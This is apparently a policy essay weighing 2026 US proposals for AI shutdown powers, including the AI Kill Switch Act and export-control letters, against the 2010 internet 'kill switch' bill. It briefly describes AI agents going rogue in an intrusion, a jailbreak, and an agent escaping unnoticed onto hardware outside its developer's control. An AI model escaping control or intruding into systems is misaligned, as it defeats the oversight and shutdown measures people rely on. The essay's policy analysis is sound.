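The export letter is probably the hardest of these to challenge, because the 2018 export act exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the statute people usually use to sue federal agencies. That may be why Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued in June, argued that the letter "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest", as Rasser reports.

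### What the 2026 bill kept from 2010

Lieu and Moran's bill keeps the basic design of S. 3480. Both bills amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002, put the power in the Department of Homeland Security, add emergency orders to duties that companies would have at all times, and leave a company's own engineers to carry out an order.

The new bill improves on the old one in some ways. It sets a deadline for the secretary to answer a company and lets the company go to court. It also lists the measures officials are most likely to order, but doesn't limit them to those. Civil-liberties groups asked for such a list in 2010 and never got one.

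But Lieu and Moran dropped most of the limits on the emergency power, including some that don't appear in the table. S. 3480 required the least disruptive means feasible and let a company propose an alternative, while the new bill calls only for a proportionate response. S. 3480 also required the director to protect privacy and civil liberties.

The text that the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs approved in 2010 would have required the director to act if a system abroad could cause a catastrophe in the United States. The director would have had to warn the system's owner and the government there, and work with them on a remedy. The AI bill covers models used worldwide, but it doesn't mention foreign governments.

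A clause in the U.S. House of Representatives bill would weaken the emergency power. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. If the secretary ordered a developer to stop a model and the switch failed, the developer could take four weeks to repair it and owe no fine, while the model kept running. The clause makes sense for a faulty log or a late report, so the sponsors could keep it for those and exclude emergency orders.

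### Would a new law restrain the old power?

Supporters of both bills argued that a clear new law would be safer than letting officials stretch an old one, which was Section 706 in 2010 and export control in 2026. Lieu wanted the government to have "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models", according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), a news story posted by his office. Rozenshtein endorsed no bill but similarly wrote that Congress must provide real standards and a defined process if Washington means to switch frontier models on and off.

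The argument works only if the new law replaces the old power or limits it. Otherwise officials have two powers and can use whichever suits them.

S. 3480 did neither. Its emergency section said that nothing in it would change the authority of the defense secretary, the attorney general or the director of national intelligence in a cyber emergency. The ban on controlling a company's system and the limit on blocking other people's traffic applied only to orders "under this section", so neither would have restricted the use of Section 706.

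The AI Kill Switch Act has no clause about other powers, so if the appeals court suspended a shutdown order, the Commerce Department could send the developer an "is informed" letter the same evening, with much the same effect. The bill would also leave officials with only the letter in a case like the June jailbreak, because no covered incident had occurred.

Supporters could reply that officials would prefer a clear power to a doubtful one, so the old power would fall out of use without repeal. The electricity record gives some reason to doubt this, because the Energy Department continued to use an older, looser section after Congress wrote the grid emergency power. But no one was attacking the grid when the department kept the Michigan coal plant open, so the example shows only that a narrow power doesn't stop officials from stretching a broad one in cases the narrow one doesn't cover.

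A better reply is that judges might infer a limit that Congress didn't write. A developer could argue that once Congress had set out how the government may shut down a model, it did not intend export law to allow the same thing without those safeguards. This might succeed against a letter like the one in June, because its legal basis was already weak. But the bill deals with incidents and export law with foreign access, so a court could easily conclude that Congress meant to keep both. The argument would have done little against Section 706, which explicitly gives the president the power to close wire facilities.

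Congress could try to settle the matter with an exclusivity clause, as it did with surveillance. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 made its own procedures, together with the criminal wiretap laws, the exclusive means of wiretapping inside the United States. After the September 11 attacks, the Bush administration monitored some international calls outside those procedures, arguing that Congress had allowed this by authorizing force against al-Qaeda. An exclusivity clause therefore may not stop a president, but it gives opponents a definite rule to cite.

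The clause would need careful wording, because S. 413, the 2011 bill, overrode Section 706 but never defined "shut down the Internet". A clause for AI could apply the same time limits, reports and court review to any federal order that cuts off public access to a covered model, whichever law officials used. The Commerce Department could still control transfers of model weights, but it would lose its quick way to act in a case like the June jailbreak. Congress would therefore have to widen the bill's trigger to include an imminent risk of serious harm.

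Rasser's proposal has the same gap. He wants a new emergency power with written findings, strict time limits and court review, but he does not say whether the Commerce Department could keep sending letters.

### Where networks and AI models differ

A hosted model is much easier to shut down than the internet, because one company can withdraw it. "Kill switch" is a fairly accurate description of an order requiring a developer to withdraw a hosted model, though it was a poor description of S. 3480.

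That changes once a model is running on computers that its developer doesn't control. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes many possible levels of intervention, from a single chip to a whole data center or from one internet address to a large group of them. The company able to act at each level may not be the developer. To stop an agent that has escaped unnoticed, officials might need several broad measures at once. They would first have to find out where the agent was running, which measures would stop it with the least disruption, and whom to call. An official trying to isolate a well-connected network has nearly the same problem.

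Cutting off the electricity would not be a reliable alternative. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper, concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do this quickly. Officials would have to locate the hardware, and data centers have backup power, which kept them running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. The emergency authority over the grid would probably not help either, because it requires an attack on the grid itself.

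Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Officials could ask websites to stop offering the download, but people would keep the copies they already had. The bill leaves these models out for now, and in August Rep. Ted Lieu based its urgency on break-ins by "advanced closed-weight models", according to his office. The bill would therefore cover the models that are easiest to stop, and would become less useful if open-weight models gained the same dangerous abilities.

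### Who is at fault

Under the 2010 proposal, a company receiving an order would have been the victim of an attack. Both the company and the government would have wanted the attack to stop, and the order would have protected the company from its customers' lawsuits. An order under the AI Kill Switch Act would stop a company's own product because of something the product did. The developer would lose sales, so it would have a stronger reason to play down the problem or argue for delay. It would also know more than anyone else about what went wrong, so the government would have a stronger reason to have its own testers.

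The difference also weakens the case for compensating the developer, since the government doesn't normally pay a carmaker for recalling a defective car. The bill offers nothing to the developer's customers, but the case for helping them is no weaker, because they would have done nothing wrong, just like the customers of a power company under attack.

### Freedom of speech

The speech objection to an AI shutdown is weaker than the one civil-liberties groups raised against an internet shutdown in 2010. An internet shutdown silences everyone it disconnects, which is why the Egyptian blackout hurt support for the American bill so badly. People who lose one AI model can still send email, publish online and use other models.

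The AI Kill Switch Act would require a developer to be able to suspend users whom the secretary identifies as likely to break the law or the developer's terms of service, and an emergency order could include that step. Terms of service often forbid things that are legal to say or ask, so after a covered incident the secretary could try to have a user suspended for breaking a company rule but no law. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, which would give the developer grounds to contest it, but the user would have no right to petition. The sponsors could avoid the problem by deleting the reference to terms of service.

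The developer's own speech is also at risk. In August a federal judge found that the government had blacklisted Anthropic to punish the company for criticizing it in public. The head of an AI company is much more likely than the owner of a water system to argue publicly with the administration, so a shutdown power over AI needs stronger protection against retaliation than S. 3480 did.

### Customers who depend on the system

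Legion LegalTech told the court in June that losing access to Anthropic's models was eroding its viability as a business, according to Rasser.

Customers can usually replace a model faster than an internet connection. Many homes have no second broadband line, but a business can switch to another developer's model. Anthropic's older models also stayed online in June. Switching is harder for a company that has built and tested its agents on one model, and a model that is better than its rivals at a vital task may be impossible to replace. Some people who lost access to Mythos 5 were defending computer networks, so the order weakened the security it was supposed to protect.

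When Rand Paul blocked Senator John Kennedy's bill in September, he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions, The Express Tribune reported. The AI Kill Switch Act would exempt most such software, because few medical products earn $500 million a year from a covered model. But if a hospital's software runs on a model that the government turns off, the software would stop working too.

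### What industry wants

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce did more than any other lobby to defeat binding security standards in 2012. But in 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for limits on their own industry. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted any power to block a model to include safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

This difference is real, but it may not be enough to pass a law. Verizon, Symantec and Microsoft spoke well of the 2010 bill, and it still failed. The Chamber spoke for many more companies, which would have had to follow the rules or feared the rules would reach them next. The equivalent group today is the businesses that use AI, and they have more to lose from a sudden shutdown than from a testing rule. Developers also support only particular rules, and no frontier developer endorsed the Kill Switch Act at its launch.

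### Acting before a crisis

The history of internet shutdown powers supports several lessons for AI. One is that Congress should write a narrow power into law before it needs one. A supporter quoted by Ted Lieu's office praised the sponsors for acting "before a crisis forces the question".

The best evidence for writing AI law before a crisis is what has happened when Congress waited. Seven weeks after Pearl Harbor, it gave the president power over wired networks. That law is still in force, and it neither requires the president to tell Congress when he uses it nor sets limits suited to a modern network. Two months after the September 11 attacks, Congress passed the transport security law that TSA used 20 years later to give orders to pipeline companies. In June 2026, officials had no law written for AI, so they used an export law and ended up switching off two models worldwide.

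Rasser has published the most detailed plan for a narrow power. An independent agency would have 72 hours to check a claim about an urgent danger. It could then issue a temporary order, which would lapse unless the agency published a written decision within 30 days. The remedies would range from a patch for a narrow jailbreak to an emergency order for an acute threat. He argues that 72 hours is enough because the agency would only have to check one claim against test results it already had.

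If Congress acts early, it may prepare for the wrong emergency. The AI Kill Switch Act would not have applied to the June jailbreak and would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face intrusion, although its sponsors cited both. Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy rejected this as another delay, and the record partly supports him, since years of Senate hearings on cybersecurity had produced no law by 2012. The only narrow emergency power that Congress passed, for the electric grid, has never been tested by a real attack, so there is no proof that such a law works.

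### Standards first, emergency orders second

Another lesson is that companies should have binding standards before officials can give them emergency orders. The electricity industry had mandatory cyber standards for seven years before Congress added the grid emergency power, and by then its regulator knew its systems. TSA imposed emergency measures on pipelines before they had binding standards, and had to rewrite those measures a year later.

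The Hugging Face intrusion also supports this order. OpenAI had a working off switch but was slow to use it, so a rule on monitoring would have been more useful than a power to order a shutdown. Colgan and colleagues similarly argue that current AI proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it.

The AI Kill Switch Act includes both standards and orders, but oddly, the binding rule would come first. CISA would have 90 days to write the rule on the ability to shut down a model and 180 days to publish voluntary standards for doing so. Companies would therefore have the rule for about three months before they received guidance on how to meet it.

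This approach has serious weaknesses. The Senate refused to pass binding standards in 2012, while emergency powers over the grid later became law. Standards are also slow to write, and an AI rule that took as long as CISA's reporting rule would describe models nobody used any more. The government also has few people to write it. Rasser reports that its AI testing center has received about $30 million in total since 2024, and he cites an estimate that a properly equipped center would need about $84 million a year.

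A performance requirement would stay useful longer than a list of technical measures. For example, a rule could require a developer to be able to stop every copy of a model under its control within an hour, and to prove it in a drill twice a year. The developer could change its methods freely.

### Leaving shutdown to companies and courts

The third lesson is that the government may not need to give the order. Network operators stopped the Slammer worm in 2003 without being told to, Colonial shut down its own pipeline in 2021, and OpenAI turned off its own agents. Kennedy's bill follows this approach. It would require developers to build a switch but let them decide when to use it.

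The approach depends on the company noticing the danger, which OpenAI was slow to do, and being willing to lose money. If David Sacks's account is right, Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable 5 when officials asked. Later tests support Anthropic's view of the flaw, but another company could be just as confident and turn out to be wrong.

If a company refused to shut down a model, Colgan and colleagues think the courts would be the realistic way to force it, though not a fast one. A judge would need a law to apply. The AI Kill Switch Act lets the attorney general sue over a violation, even one that has not happened yet, but running a dangerous model is not in itself a violation. Congress could let the attorney general ask a judge for a short shutdown on evidence of serious danger. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within a day in urgent cases. Going to a judge would be slower than a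 letter from a cabinet secretary, but the government would have to show its evidence to someone outside the administration before the model was shut down.
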